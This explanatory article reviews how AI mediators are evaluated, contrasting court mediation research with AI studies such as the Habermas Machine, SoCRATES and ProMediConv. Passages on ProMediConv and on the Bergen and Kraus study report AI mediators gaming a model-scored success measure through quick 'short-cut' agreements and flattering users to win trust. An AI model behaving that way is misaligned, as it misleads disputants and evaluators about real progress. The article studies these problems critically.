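# What research on professional mediation implies for judging AI mediators

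## Mediation, AI mediators and the outcomes that can be measured

In mediation, a third party (the mediator) helps the people in a dispute (the disputants) reach their own agreement. Courts offer it to people suing over unpaid bills, and it is also common in divorces, labour negotiations and quarrels between neighbours. The mediator cannot decide the case. Under the Singapore Convention on Mediation, a treaty on mediated settlements in international trade, a process can count as mediation whatever it is called, but the mediator must be a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution".

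Judges have that authority, and so do arbitrators, private decision-makers whom the disputants agree to use in place of a judge. People who choose binding arbitration waive their right to a trial and accept the arbitrator's decision as final, according to *Arbitration and Court Directed Mediation*, from California's Monterey County Superior Court. In mediation, the disputants produce the outcome themselves, a difference that Morris-Sharma stressed in a United Nations lecture. Nothing binds them until they reach and sign a settlement, according to *Overview of Arbitration & Mediation*, a guide from FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers.

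What a mediator may do, short of deciding the dispute, varies from place to place. In the District Court of Maryland, mediators neither evaluate the case nor suggest solutions, but the lawyers who run its separate "settlement conferences" may do both. Other programmes are less strict. *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) reviewed 47 studies for the American Bar Association. The third parties in those studies did everything from asking open questions to recommending a particular deal. AI products labelled "mediator" can differ just as much.

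AI systems now do parts of a mediator's work, and their developers mostly judge them by whether people approve of the result right away. Researchers who study human mediators have also followed up with the disputants and checked court files months later.

### A small-claims case from referral to signature

Suppose a plumber in Maryland sues a homeowner over an unpaid $900 bill, and the homeowner says the leak came back within a week. Both turn up on the day of the trial. Their case then follows the routine that researchers observed in Baltimore City and three Maryland counties for the Maryland Judiciary's *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016).

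In Baltimore, the courtroom clerk sets aside suitable files, and a mediator goes from courtroom to courtroom to collect them. In the other three counties, the judge refers people directly. Some judges encourage litigants to try mediation. One judge in a Maryland Judiciary study of referrals told them that at a trial "somebody is going to win and somebody is going to lose". If the plumber and the homeowner both agree to try mediation, the mediator takes them to a private room in the courthouse.

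In the session, the mediator asks the disputants what brought them in and hears each side out. When the homeowner describes coming home to water on the kitchen floor, the mediator might reply that it sounds as if she felt angry and wants a repair that lasts. Stating back the emotions and interests that disputants have expressed is called *reflecting*. The Maryland observers counted a tentative paraphrase as reflecting, but they counted the same sentence opening with "clearly" as the mediator's own opinion.

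When the talk turns to solutions, a mediator may ask both people what would solve the problem, sum up their ideas and check how each idea would work for them. This is *eliciting*. If the plumber offers to come back and redo the joint, asking him when is still eliciting. The observers separately coded questions that introduced the mediator's own idea, such as asking whether the plumber would also give a written guarantee when nobody had mentioned one. A mediator who remarks that $900 is steep for an hour's work, recommends splitting the difference or predicts how the judge will rule goes further, and is *offering opinions and solutions*.

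If the talks stall, the mediator may ask the homeowner to wait outside and speak to the plumber alone, in a private meeting called a *caucus*. There the plumber may admit that he would take $600. Before the homeowner returns, the mediator asks him which parts of the conversation can be shared with her. In the Maryland coding, conveying the plumber's offer did not count as a technique, but promising to push hard for it did, as a form of support for one side.

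The mediator may also pressure the disputants to concede or settle, for instance by telling the homeowner that she has to compromise or by warning both of them against leaving without a deal. This is called *pressing*, or directive mediation. Wissler also counts criticizing a disputant as pressing. Across the studies she reviewed, eliciting generally had better results than pressing, though no technique had the same effect in every study.

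Say the two agree that the plumber will redo the joint by Friday and the homeowner will pay $600 in two instalments. They sign, go back to the courtroom and choose what happens to the lawsuit. The District Court of Maryland's *Case Disposition Information Sheet* sets out the options. If either side still has something to do after that day, the court dismisses the case on the agreed terms and may reopen it if one side breaks them. The homeowner can also consent in advance to a judgment that takes effect if she defaults, for a stated sum less whatever she has paid by then. If they had not agreed, they would normally have gone back to the courtroom for trial, according to the court's *ADR in the District Court* (ADR, or alternative dispute resolution, covers mediation and related processes).

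According to the British government's guide *Make a court claim for money*, people with small claims of £10,000 or less must attend mediation, and a judge can penalise those who do not. The mediator telephones each side separately, in an appointment of up to an hour, and the two sides never have to speak to each other. Any verbal agreement they reach is legally binding. The whole session is in effect a caucus, as it is when an AI system takes each side's messages privately.

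### Three kinds of AI mediator

**Statement drafters** look for wording that a divided group can accept. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts several candidate group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, based on that person's written opinion, and a ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the strongest. The participants themselves then rank the statements they see, criticize the winner in writing and vote again on revised versions, all without having to address one another.

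**Chat mediators** step into a conversation between disputants. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) summarises experiments in which language models rephrased hostile messages, suggested to a human mediator how to intervene, and proposed solutions on request, while the human stayed in control. Other researchers have built agents that rewrite messages in business negotiations when the wording breaks social norms. Chat mediators are the kind closest to the Maryland courthouse session. They can reflect, elicit, offer opinions, press or open a private channel, and they leave a written record of doing so.

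**Preparation assistants** work with one side before the disputants meet. Human mediators also hold such meetings, but many skip them. In a survey of over 1,000 mediators that Bergen and Kraus cite, 34% had no substantive contact with the parties before the session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases. Bergen and Kraus's system is a chain of language-model modules. One infers the user's priorities and emotional state. Another conducts the conversation, which starts with building rapport, moves on to trade-offs, and then turns to the other side's perspective. A third checks each reply before the user sees it, and a fourth writes a report for the human mediator.

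Bergen and Kraus tried the assistant on students preparing for a dispute with two roommates over chores, noise and guests. Each student talked for eight to ten minutes with either the AI or a professional mediator and filled in questionnaires before and after. Because the roommates were fictional, the study could measure how ready the students felt, but not whether they would have reached a deal.

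A tool that gets information from only one side of a dispute may not count as a mediator. Bergen and Kraus reply that it copies what human mediators do in their preparatory meetings, and that every party can have one at the same time.

### Where courts and companies use them in late 2026

The nearest thing to an AI mediator in wide public use is probably amica, an Australian online tool for separating couples. Jason Ward describes it in *Le bien-fondé de la médiation judiciaire assistée par IA* (2026), an opinion piece in CBA National, the Canadian Bar Association's magazine. National Legal Aid developed amica with government support, and since 2020 it has helped more than 17,000 couples agree on property and some parenting questions. That figure does not measure how many couples kept to their agreements. A private company, ODR.com, launched a similar platform in 2024 and markets it to family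 courts in Canada and the United States. Ward wants courts to host AI family mediation themselves. He thinks families are usually held up less by the law than by a shortage of impartial people to help them, and he writes that no jurisdiction has yet built a system to remove that bottleneck.

Commercial platforms are multiplying, though those described as "AI-powered" can rely on a good deal of human labour. The Indian company Jupitice (2026) reports that its platform, which uses a network of over 3,000 human arbitrators and conciliators, has resolved more than 116,000 disputes. On December 4, Resolution.inc (2026) announced a platform where businesses, customers and AI agents can settle disputes by mutual agreement and mediation.

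Several of the tools that courts and established providers have released help with tasks related to mediation but do not mediate. Singapore's courts worked with the company Harvey on a program that summarises case documents (Singapore Judiciary, *New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users*). The program opened to the public on December 2, 2025 (Mothership, *Making small claims at S'pore State Courts*, 2025). It helps people understand and present their cases but does not mediate between them. A drafting tool from the American Arbitration Association (2026) writes the contract in which disputants agree to mediate.

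The American Arbitration Association also runs an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone, which it announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). An arbitrator decides the dispute, so evaluators should not compare this system with mediators. A simulator based on it, released in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026), is more like the preparation assistants, because one party submits its documents and sees how an arbitrator might rule.

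Disputants also use AI to prepare without a court or mediator arranging it. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers complain that clients who consult AI arrive with unrealistic expectations and irrelevant or inaccurate case law, and that this makes cases harder to settle. These complaints suggest that disputants can feel well prepared without being ready to compromise.

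### The chain of outcomes

A mediation produces many results at different times. The table lists them in the order they occur, with timings for a small-claims case like the plumber's.

| Outcome | What an evaluator can record | When it becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Which disputes a judge, clerk or platform sends to mediation | Before the session |
| Participation | Whether both sides take part | At the start |
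| Agreement | Whether they sign, on all issues or only some | End of the session |
| Satisfaction | What they think of the mediator, the process and the result | The same day, and again months later |
| Compliance | Whether they pay, repair or return what they promised | From the first due date |
| Relationship | Whether they can talk and deal with each other | The same day, and again months later |
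| Renewed dispute or return to court | New conflict, or a court filing to enforce the agreement | Months to years later |

A settlement rate is hard to interpret without knowing the stage from which cases were counted, because some drop out along the way. The District Court of Maryland's *Mediation in Rent Court* gives figures for a 2016 pilot in Baltimore. Of the landlords and tenants the court referred, 85% took part, and 81% of those reached agreement. The court advertises the 81% as its settlement rate, but the rate among all those referred was about 69%. Neither figure shows whether the tenants then paid.

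Later outcomes need their own measurements. *Durability*, whether an agreement still holds after a stated time, can only be measured by following up months later. In the Maryland study, researchers gave participants questionnaires before the session and at the end of the court process, then telephoned them from about three months on (4.3 months on average). After a year, they searched the court records for *enforcement actions*, which are filings that ask the court to carry out an earlier agreement or judgment.

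Good early outcomes do not guarantee good later ones. Maryland participants who reached an agreement were more satisfied on the day than those who did not, but reaching one had no statistically significant effect on the long-term outcomes in the same study. A companion comparison was more encouraging for mediation as a whole. Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter found that small-claims cases settled through mediation or a settlement conference were less likely to return for enforcement within the next year than cases that went straight to trial.

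### Endorsing a statement and signing a settlement

Statement drafters are usually judged by *endorsement*, a participant's approval of a statement or proposal when they read it or soon after. Endorsement is measured at the same point as agreement and satisfaction, at the end of the session. The predicted rankings inside the Habermas Machine come even earlier, because they forecast people's endorsement of a text they have not yet read.

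Endorsement of an AI mediator's statement is closer to satisfaction than to agreement, although endorsing and agreeing both involve saying yes to a piece of writing. When the homeowner signs, she owes $600 by certain dates, and the plumber gives up $300 of his claim and an evening of his time. If either defaults, the other has a remedy in court. A person who approves a group statement on the voting age takes on no obligation. That person would also lose nothing by refusing, whereas disputants who refuse to settle go back to the courtroom for a trial that one of them will probably lose.

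Approval and settlement therefore don't always go together. A disputant may sign a settlement she dislikes because the trial looks worse, and a group may warmly approve a paragraph even though its members would resist paying for what it recommends. A statement can also win a vote while some of the group still object to it, whereas the plumber and the homeowner must both accept a deal. For these reasons, an 80% endorsement rate can't be compared directly with an 80% settlement rate.

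Compliance doesn't apply to a statement that only expresses a view, because nobody has promised to do anything. Some of the later outcomes can still be measured. An evaluator can ask the same people a few months later whether they still approve of the text and whether they get along better with those who disagreed. If a public body commissioned the exercise, the evaluator can also check whether it acted on the result and whether the group still supported the policy once it took effect.

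## How AI mediators are scored today

Evaluators of AI mediators nearly always take their last measurement within minutes of the session. Some ask people whether they approve of a statement, some count how many disputants walked away, and others have a language model read a simulated dispute and rate how close the two sides came.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine set the pattern for scoring AI mediators. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom and published the results in October 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The technology is now old, as both of its models are adapted from Chinchilla, a language model that predates ChatGPT. But the experiments involved far more people than any of the later ones described below.

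In a typical session, a group of five spent about an hour on three questions, with five minutes to write their opinions on each. The system then drafted group statements, ranked them using a voting rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, and revised them.

The researchers had trained the model that predicts people's rankings, which they call a "personalized reward model", on earlier participants' rankings. The system therefore learned to produce endorsement, which was also the main thing the experiments measured.

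To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. These mediators received some training in writing group statements, and a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement to the AI's. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that these mediators were not professionals. They also did very little of what a mediator does, since they only wrote one statement per question from the group's written opinions and could not revise it after hearing criticism.

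Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly, and this held after the researchers adjusted for length (the AI's statements averaged about 126 words, the humans' 105). A group of 155 outside raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority view. The raters saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The article's summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the AI's advantages. This may refer to the raters' judgment that the AI's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

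The result is a modest win over amateurs at a writing task. It is little evidence of how the system would compare with a trained mediator who can ask questions.

To measure opinion change, the researchers asked participants to rate their positions on the questions before and after each session, then calculated how lopsided each group was. If four of five people agree that taxes are too high and one disagrees, the score is 80 minus 20, or 60 points. After using the Habermas Machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

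To check whether people had moved simply because they had seen each other's views, the researchers had another 75 groups read and rate each other's opinions without any group statement. The score did not change in those groups, which makes the effect hard to dismiss. The effect may not depend on AI, though, because an exploratory analysis found that opinions converged similarly when the group had preferred the human's statement.

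People also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%. But minority opinions had a weight of about 36% in the revised statements, although minorities made up only 29% of a divided group on average. An evaluator who read only the statements would have concluded that the process favoured the minority.

Participants filled in the final survey immediately after the last round. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to represent the UK population met online for an hour a week over three weeks. In one session, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. The surveys the article describes came just before and just after the deliberation, though the researchers could easily have asked the same people again a week later.

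### What the developers and a critic say is missing

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the system's developers (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) acknowledge that participants never meet, so they have little chance to build trust or empathy. They write that whether people need these to accept a proposal in the long run and carry it out "remains an empirical question".

They also worry that a system aiming for endorsement in much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The safest way to win approval from a thousand people is to leave out everything that anyone could object to, and an evaluator who counted only approvals would score the resulting statement highly.

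The other gaps concern what people do when the result matters. The system relies on sincere opinions, but someone who understands roughly how it works could exaggerate to pull the statement toward their own view. Nobody in the experiments had much reason to try, since no policy depended on the outcome. The developers list good faith under "genuine political stakes" as an open question. Their survey results offer some reassurance, since participants felt most of the time that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

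Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, makes a broader objection in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. The study measured agreement and endorsement but not trust, mutual respect or empathy. The AI might have found wording that everyone could accept while leaving the underlying tensions unchanged, an outcome Sætra calls "the illusion of consensus".

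The opinion data show that people changed their positions on the issues, so the agreement went beyond wording. But the experiment did not measure how people's attitudes to each other changed, so Sætra is right that it can't settle that question.

Sætra also asks whether people judge a statement differently when they know a machine wrote it. If they see the AI as neutral, they may examine its statements less critically. Evaluators could easily test for a difference by showing the same statement to two groups and telling only one that an AI wrote it.

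### SoCRATES and the share of the gap closed

Real mediations are confidential, and recruiting thousands of participants is expensive, so many researchers have replaced the disputants with language models. Simulation also lets them run the same dispute with and without a mediator. This comparison is useful because some disputes settle without any help.

An early system of this kind, ProMediate, had a language model score the level of agreement on every topic after every message. In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that this produces a lot of noise, because most messages have nothing to do with most topics. In their benchmark, released in June, the judging model updates a topic's score only when the disputants discuss that topic or shift their position on it.

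The benchmark has 40 scenarios based on real public disputes, from consumer purchases to international conflicts. The researchers ran each candidate scenario three times without a mediator and kept only those that deadlocked every time. The mediator sees the background and the conversation but not the disputants' private priorities. It decides after each message whether to step in. The researchers also vary the scenarios, for instance by adding a third disputant or by making both sides hot-tempered.

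The main score is *consensus gain*. At the end of a run, the judge rates agreement on each topic from 1 to 5, and the researchers convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and average them. Call the result S. Then:

consensus gain = 100 × (S with mediator − S without mediator) ÷ (1 − S without mediator)

Suppose the plumber and the homeowner disagree about the price and the repair. Without a mediator, they end at 2 out of 5 on both topics, which is 0.25 on the new scale. With one, they end at 3 on both, or 0.5. The gain is 100 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or about 33, which means the mediator has closed a third of the gap. They may still not have signed an agreement.

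OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini did best, with an average gain of 34.4, just ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 33.0. The weakest of the eight models, Qwen3-30B, averaged 15.7, and in consumer and other transactional disputes it left the parties further apart than having no mediator. Across all eight models, the average gain was 41.3 in transactional disputes but only 16.6 in disputes within organisations. Stepping in quickly didn't help much. The two models that stepped in fastest when agreement fell, Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B, had the two lowest gains.

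These figures do not show the limit of what AI can do, because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases and the two commercial models they tested were small, cheap ones. They used the full-size GPT-5.4 to write the scenarios and tried both it and Gemini 3.1 Pro as simulated disputants, but they did not test either of them, or any Claude model, as a mediator. The paper has no scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which all came out after it.

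In the judge's own test, two experts rated 1,844 excerpts from the simulated mediations. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the experts' ratings (1 is the highest possible), compared with 0.37 for ProMediate's method and 0.33 for people without expertise. For the final excerpt of each dispute, the judge's correlation was 0.80.

That is good evidence that the judge assesses a transcript much as an expert would, but not that real disputants would have said the same things or settled. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the disputants, judges the transcripts and is also one of the eight mediators. It came third, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but a cautious evaluator would use different models for these roles.

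Yun and colleagues chose consensus as their outcome because they could score it consistently. They say they left satisfaction, fairness, trust and emotional repair for later.

### Agreements that leave the dispute in place

Two research groups in China and Singapore have looked for cases in which simulated disputants say yes too easily.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, took 330 civil disputes from a database run by China's Supreme People's Court and simulated more than 14,000 mediations of them. Their system, AgentMediation, has four measures of the outcome:

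- **Success rate** is the share of cases in which every simulated party accepts the final proposal.
- **Satisfaction** is how the simulated parties rate the result.
- **Consensus** is a judging model's rating of how far they came to agree on the main issues.
- **Litigation risk** is the judging model's estimate of how likely the dispute is to end up in court.

In the standard set-up, 82% of mediations succeeded. On scales from 0 to 100, satisfaction averaged 55, consensus 71 and litigation risk 24.

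Litigation risk is the judge model's guess from the transcript, not an observed later outcome like those in the Maryland study. The researchers compared the model's ratings with those of legal experts on 50 cases for each measure, using kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for litigation risk, 0.52 for consensus and 0.36 for satisfaction, on which the experts also agreed little with each other (0.34). The model therefore estimates the risk of a lawsuit roughly as lawyers do, but nobody can check whether the lawyers were right, because the settlements were simulated and have no court records.

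Chen and colleagues then told all the simulated parties to put the other side's interests first. Mediation succeeded 97% of the time, and consensus rose to 75.5, but satisfaction stayed at 53. The researchers call this "surface-level consensus", in which people agree outwardly while their own needs go unmet.

The idea is plausible, but these numbers are weak support for it. Satisfaction was well below consensus in the standard set-up too, and fell by only about one point when the parties became accommodating. The litigation risk score should worry an evaluator more. It was 17 in this condition, lower than in any other. If accommodating people do come to regret their deals, the judge gave its best risk score to the agreements most likely to break down.

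*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, "short-cut resolution". The AI mediator gets everyone to agree quickly without dealing with all of their claims, and the scoring model counts this as a success. In the plumber's case, the mediator might secure a deal on the $900 and end the session before anyone mentions the leak.

To detect such cases, the researchers track each party's attitude through four ordered states, on the theory that people change their behaviour in stages. Their measure, the Mean Attribute Difference, is the average number of steps the parties move from start to end. If the plumber moves up two steps and the homeowner one, the case scores 1.5.

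The attitude score and the success rate can favour different systems. Wei and colleagues trained their own mediator, ProMediAgent, partly by rewarding it for outcomes that another model scored as successful. It had the highest success rate of any system they tested, at 91%, but an attitude score of 0.99. An untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded in only 77% of cases with a special prompting method, yet it scored 1.09. The researchers explain that ProMediAgent's training did not reward it for changing attitudes.

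Eight experienced human mediators also judged whether the simulated cases had really been resolved. Their verdicts correlated with the attitude measure at 0.74, although the rank correlation was weaker (0.58) and just missed statistical significance. The models in this study are old and include GPT-3.5. Disputants who arrive almost ready to settle can move up only a few steps on the measure, so a mediator who handles them well gets little credit.

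*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to cultural conflicts. It uses 1,661 generated dialogues of about ten turns each and measures whether a speaker becomes more accepting of cultural differences after the mediator steps in. One of its two measures is meant to capture the "persistence" of the improvement, but it checks only whether the improvement lasts until the end of the chat. Six models asked to pick the right moment to intervene chose correctly 11% to 36% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

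### How well simulated disputants stand in for people

The success rate in a simulation depends heavily on how researchers instruct the disputants. Using the same cases and the same mediating model, Chen and colleagues found that 11% of mediations succeeded when all parties were told to compete and 99% when all were told to collaborate. A success rate of 82% therefore reflects the instructions at least as much as the mediator, and it should not be compared with a court's settlement rate.

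Researchers check that their simulations are realistic, but the checks are narrow. In SoCRATES, people read pairs of conversations and picked the one with the more hot-tempered disputant. They were right 87% of the time for the model chosen to play the disputants, which shows that the model follows instructions about temper, but not that a real angry homeowner would calm down at the same words as a simulated one. Chen and colleagues had legal experts compare 20 simulated mediations with human versions, and on most points the experts had no preference. However, because the real sessions were confidential, other legal experts had written the human versions from case summaries.

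In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) had language models write calming messages for hostile arguments on Reddit. They scored the messages with a judging model and also had a model simulate the users' replies. The two methods produced different trends. The researchers suggest that models behave differently when they write both sides of a conversation than when they respond to real users.

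Simulated disputants also have nothing to lose. A simulated plumber who accepts $600 won't regret giving up the other $300, and can't break the deal later. Simulations are still useful for finding mediators that fail outright, or that stop working when a third party joins. A mediator that can't help cooperative simulated people reach agreement is unlikely to do better with real ones, but good results in simulation are much harder to interpret.

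### Two experiments with people

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports one of the few experiments that compare an AI mediator with both a human mediator and no mediator. In the dispute, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The two have also posted bad reviews of each other. They can bargain over the refund, the two reviews and apologies, and either can walk away.

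In the study, 164 people played the seller, and the buyer was always an AI, GPT-4o. The AI mediator used two versions of GPT-5, a small one to decide when to step in and a larger one to write the messages. The human mediators were 50 crowdworkers with no special training, who worked from a page of instructions. They earned a bonus only if the disputants reached a deal, which gave them a reason to push for one.

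| Condition | Disputes | Ended in a walk-away |
|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 55 | 47.3% |
| No mediator | 59 | 54.2% |
| Novice human mediator | 50 | 58.0% |

The AI did best, but chance could easily have produced the differences (p = 0.53). The experiment was also too small to rule out either a large benefit or some harm. A rough 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from 25 percentage points fewer walk-aways with the AI than with no mediator to 11 points more.

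The other results are more favourable to the AI. Negative emotion in the sellers' replies fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the AI's messages, while the human mediators made no significant difference. But a language model assigned these scores, which combine anger, sadness and fear. When Hale and Gratch checked the scores against human ratings, the correlation was 0.58 for anger, 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. The finding is therefore mainly about anger, and for anger alone the difference between the conditions fell just short of significance.

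They also compared the total points both sides earned. When the buyer and the seller cared about different things, and so had more to trade, the total was higher with the AI mediator than with a human mediator, though the result was borderline (p = 0.056). The analysis left out the disputes without a mediator, so it can't show whether the AI helped or the novice human mediators made things worse.

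One likely reason for the difference is that the AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, while the human mediators did so at 7%. Both could see how much each side cared about each issue, which a real mediator has to find out by asking. The experiment also could not show whether such suggestions help agreements last.

The other experiment, by Bergen and Kraus, did use professional mediators. Students prepared for a dispute with fictional roommates, 20 with the AI and 18 with a professional. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. Confidence in a good outcome for everyone also rose by similar amounts in the two groups. Bergen and Kraus call the two "broadly comparable". That describes the results fairly, but a sizeable difference could go undetected in groups this small. Neither kind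 of mediator made the students feel significantly better prepared to understand the other side.

The transcripts are more revealing than the questionnaires. About 37% of the AI's messages affirmed the student in some way, compared with 19% of the professionals'. Students who had talked to the AI later rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (up 0.20 points on average). Those who had talked to a professional rated them as less important (down 0.36), a result a mediator would much prefer because it suggests that the students had become more flexible.

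Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to affirm less and challenge more, and tested it on another 22 students. Affirmation fell to 17%. Confidence in negotiating rose significantly, but the increase in trust was smaller than before and no longer significant. The researchers did not compare the two versions directly, so these results only suggest that less affirmation builds less trust. If so, evaluators who choose the mediator that users trust most after ten minutes may be favoring one that flatters them.

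### When each evaluation stops

| Evaluation | Disputants | Comparison | Outcome measured | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues) | Real people with differing opinions | Statements by untrained or briefly trained people; exchange of opinions alone | Preference, endorsement, change in opinion | Right after the session |
| SoCRATES (Yun and colleagues) | Simulated | Same dispute with no mediator | Agreement, as rated by a model | End of the simulated chat |
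| AgentMediation (Chen and colleagues) | Simulated | Different instructions, causes and models | Acceptance, satisfaction, consensus, estimated litigation risk | End of the simulated chat |
| ProMediConv (Wei and colleagues) | Simulated | Other AI mediators | Success and change in attitude | End of the simulated chat |
| CC-Mediation (Lee and colleagues) | Simulated | Other AI mediators | Acceptance of cultural differences | End of the simulated chat |
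| Reddit arguments (Li and colleagues) | Real threads with simulated replies | Original thread; messages written by people | Quality of the message, hostility of the replies | End of the simulated replies |
| Jersey dispute (Hale and Gratch) | Real seller, AI buyer | Novice human mediator; no mediator | Walk-aways, emotion, points gained | End of the dispute |
| Roommate preparation (Bergen and Kraus) | Real student, fictional roommates | Professional mediators | Trust, confidence, readiness | Right after the talk |

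These evaluations stop at agreement and same-day satisfaction in the sequence of outcomes from referral to a return to court. None measures compliance, renewed conflict or a return to court. None reports whether two real disputants got along better afterwards, or whether any participant was still satisfied months later.

Some of these studies would have needed a different design to make a follow-up possible. In Hale and Gratch's study, the sellers had no real refund to pay, so a follow-up could not have checked whether they kept a promise to pay it.

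## Counting agreements against a fair comparison

In August 2026, Jamaica's justice minister, Delroy Chuck, urged people to "mediate before they litigate" and said that about 80% of the matters parish courts referred to mediation had settled (*Chuck continues push for mediation before litigation*, Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). Before drawing conclusions from that figure, an evaluator would want to know which cases it includes and how many of them would have settled without a mediator.

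### One hundred disputes, counted six ways

Suppose a court refers 100 disputes to an AI mediator. In 15 of them, the two sides settle on their own before the session. In another 25, one side refuses or doesn't turn up. The other 60 take part, but 10 of those are still going when the evaluator counts. Of the 50 finished cases, 24 ended in full agreement on the day, 6 in agreement on some issues and 20 in no agreement. Over the next month, 8 of those 20 settle, and nothing else changes.

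| What counts as settling | Out of | Settlement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement on the day | 100 referred | 24% |
| Full agreement on the day | 60 that took part | 40% |
| Full agreement on the day | 50 that finished | 48% |
| Full or partial agreement on the day | 50 that finished | 60% |
| Full or partial agreement on the day, or settlement within a month | 50 that finished | 76% |
| Full settlement within a month, with or without a session | 100 referred | 47% |

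The operator could honestly advertise any of these figures. A court deciding whether to adopt the system should use the rate across all 100 referrals, because people who refuse or don't turn up still need a judge. The rate among those who took part is a better guide to what happens in the session, but a tedious sign-up process can raise it by driving away people who aren't keen.

Counting only finished cases is especially risky with AI mediators. Someone who dislikes a human mediator's proposal usually has to say so, but someone typing to an AI can close the window. If the evaluator classifies that dispute as unfinished, the refusal isn't counted.

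Real programmes make all of these choices. The University of Strathclyde Mediation Clinic's *Mediation Clinic Annual Report* (2025) lists 401 referrals from Scottish courts, 268 mediations and 190 settlements, and gives the rate as 71%. Out of all referrals, it is 47%. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York includes unfinished cases in its rate. It reports that 895 of 2,342 cases settled (38%), but 343 of those cases had not finished mediation, and without them the rate is 45%. The Georgia Office of Dispute Resolution (2008) counted 18,593 agreements in 25,198 completed cases, or 74%, but that total combines full and partial agreements. A plumber and a homeowner who agreed on the repair but not the price would count as a success, even though they would still need a judge to settle the price.

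About a third of referrals in Strathclyde and about a quarter in Georgia did not complete mediation. Either far fewer cases drop out in Jamaica, or its 80% figure excludes those that do.

### What happens without a mediator

Few civil cases reach trial, even without mediation. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts, points out that court mediation therefore mostly replaces other ways of resolving cases before trial, rather than trials themselves.

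Vidal, Kaasa and Harmon (2019), as summarised in Resolution Systems Institute's *General Civil*, followed 4,083 cases that the civil court in Washington, DC, had assigned to mediation. Of these, 78% settled and only 5% ended in a trial or a similar outcome. But only 12% of all cases settled at the mediation session, while 45% settled before it and 21% afterwards. The mediators' contribution could be more than 12 percentage points, because some people may have settled early to avoid the session, and others may have settled later because of what they heard there. It could also be less, because some of the 12% would have settled later anyway.

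Counting settlements among similar disputes that had no mediator shows how many the AI mediator added. Suppose the court in the invented example leaves another 100 such disputes without a mediator, and 40 of them settle by the same date. The AI mediator has then added 7 settlements per 100 referrals (47 minus 40), though its operator can still advertise 76%. The consensus gain in SoCRATES involves the same kind of subtraction for simulated disputes.

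It is much harder to find 100 disputes that are really similar. Resolution Systems Institute, an American non-profit that works on court mediation, summarises a study that compared 627 mediated cases with 1,400 unmediated ones in a Georgia court. Only 34% of the mediated cases settled in mediation, but 68% settled at some point without a judge's decision, compared with 59% of the unmediated cases. The mediated cases also went to trial more often, at 11.2% compared with 5.4%. In samples this large, neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

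Mediated cases settled more often and also went to trial more often, so fewer of them must have ended with a judge's decision short of a trial. By subtraction, that happened in about 21% of the mediated cases and 36% of the unmediated ones. Such decisions include default judgments, which a court gives when the defendant never responds, and nobody can mediate with a defendant who never responds. So the court was probably sending mediators the cases in which both sides were active, and those cases would have produced more settlements and more trials whatever the mediators did. The court never referred more than 6% of its cases, so it could be selective.

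The Institute's page lists these figures under the title of an evaluation of Iowa's programmes, but they almost certainly come from Hartley (2002), *Alternative dispute resolution in civil justice systems*. The page describes a court in "Mountain County", Georgia, which is the setting of Hartley's book. The Institute's separate entry for the book also prints the wrong method, which belongs to a study of 93 cases from Michigan Courts.

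### Who ends up in mediation

The Georgia result is probably a *selection effect*, a difference caused by which cases the researchers compared and not by what the mediators did. Cases reach mediation mainly because people volunteer or a court refers them, and both routes can distort a comparison.

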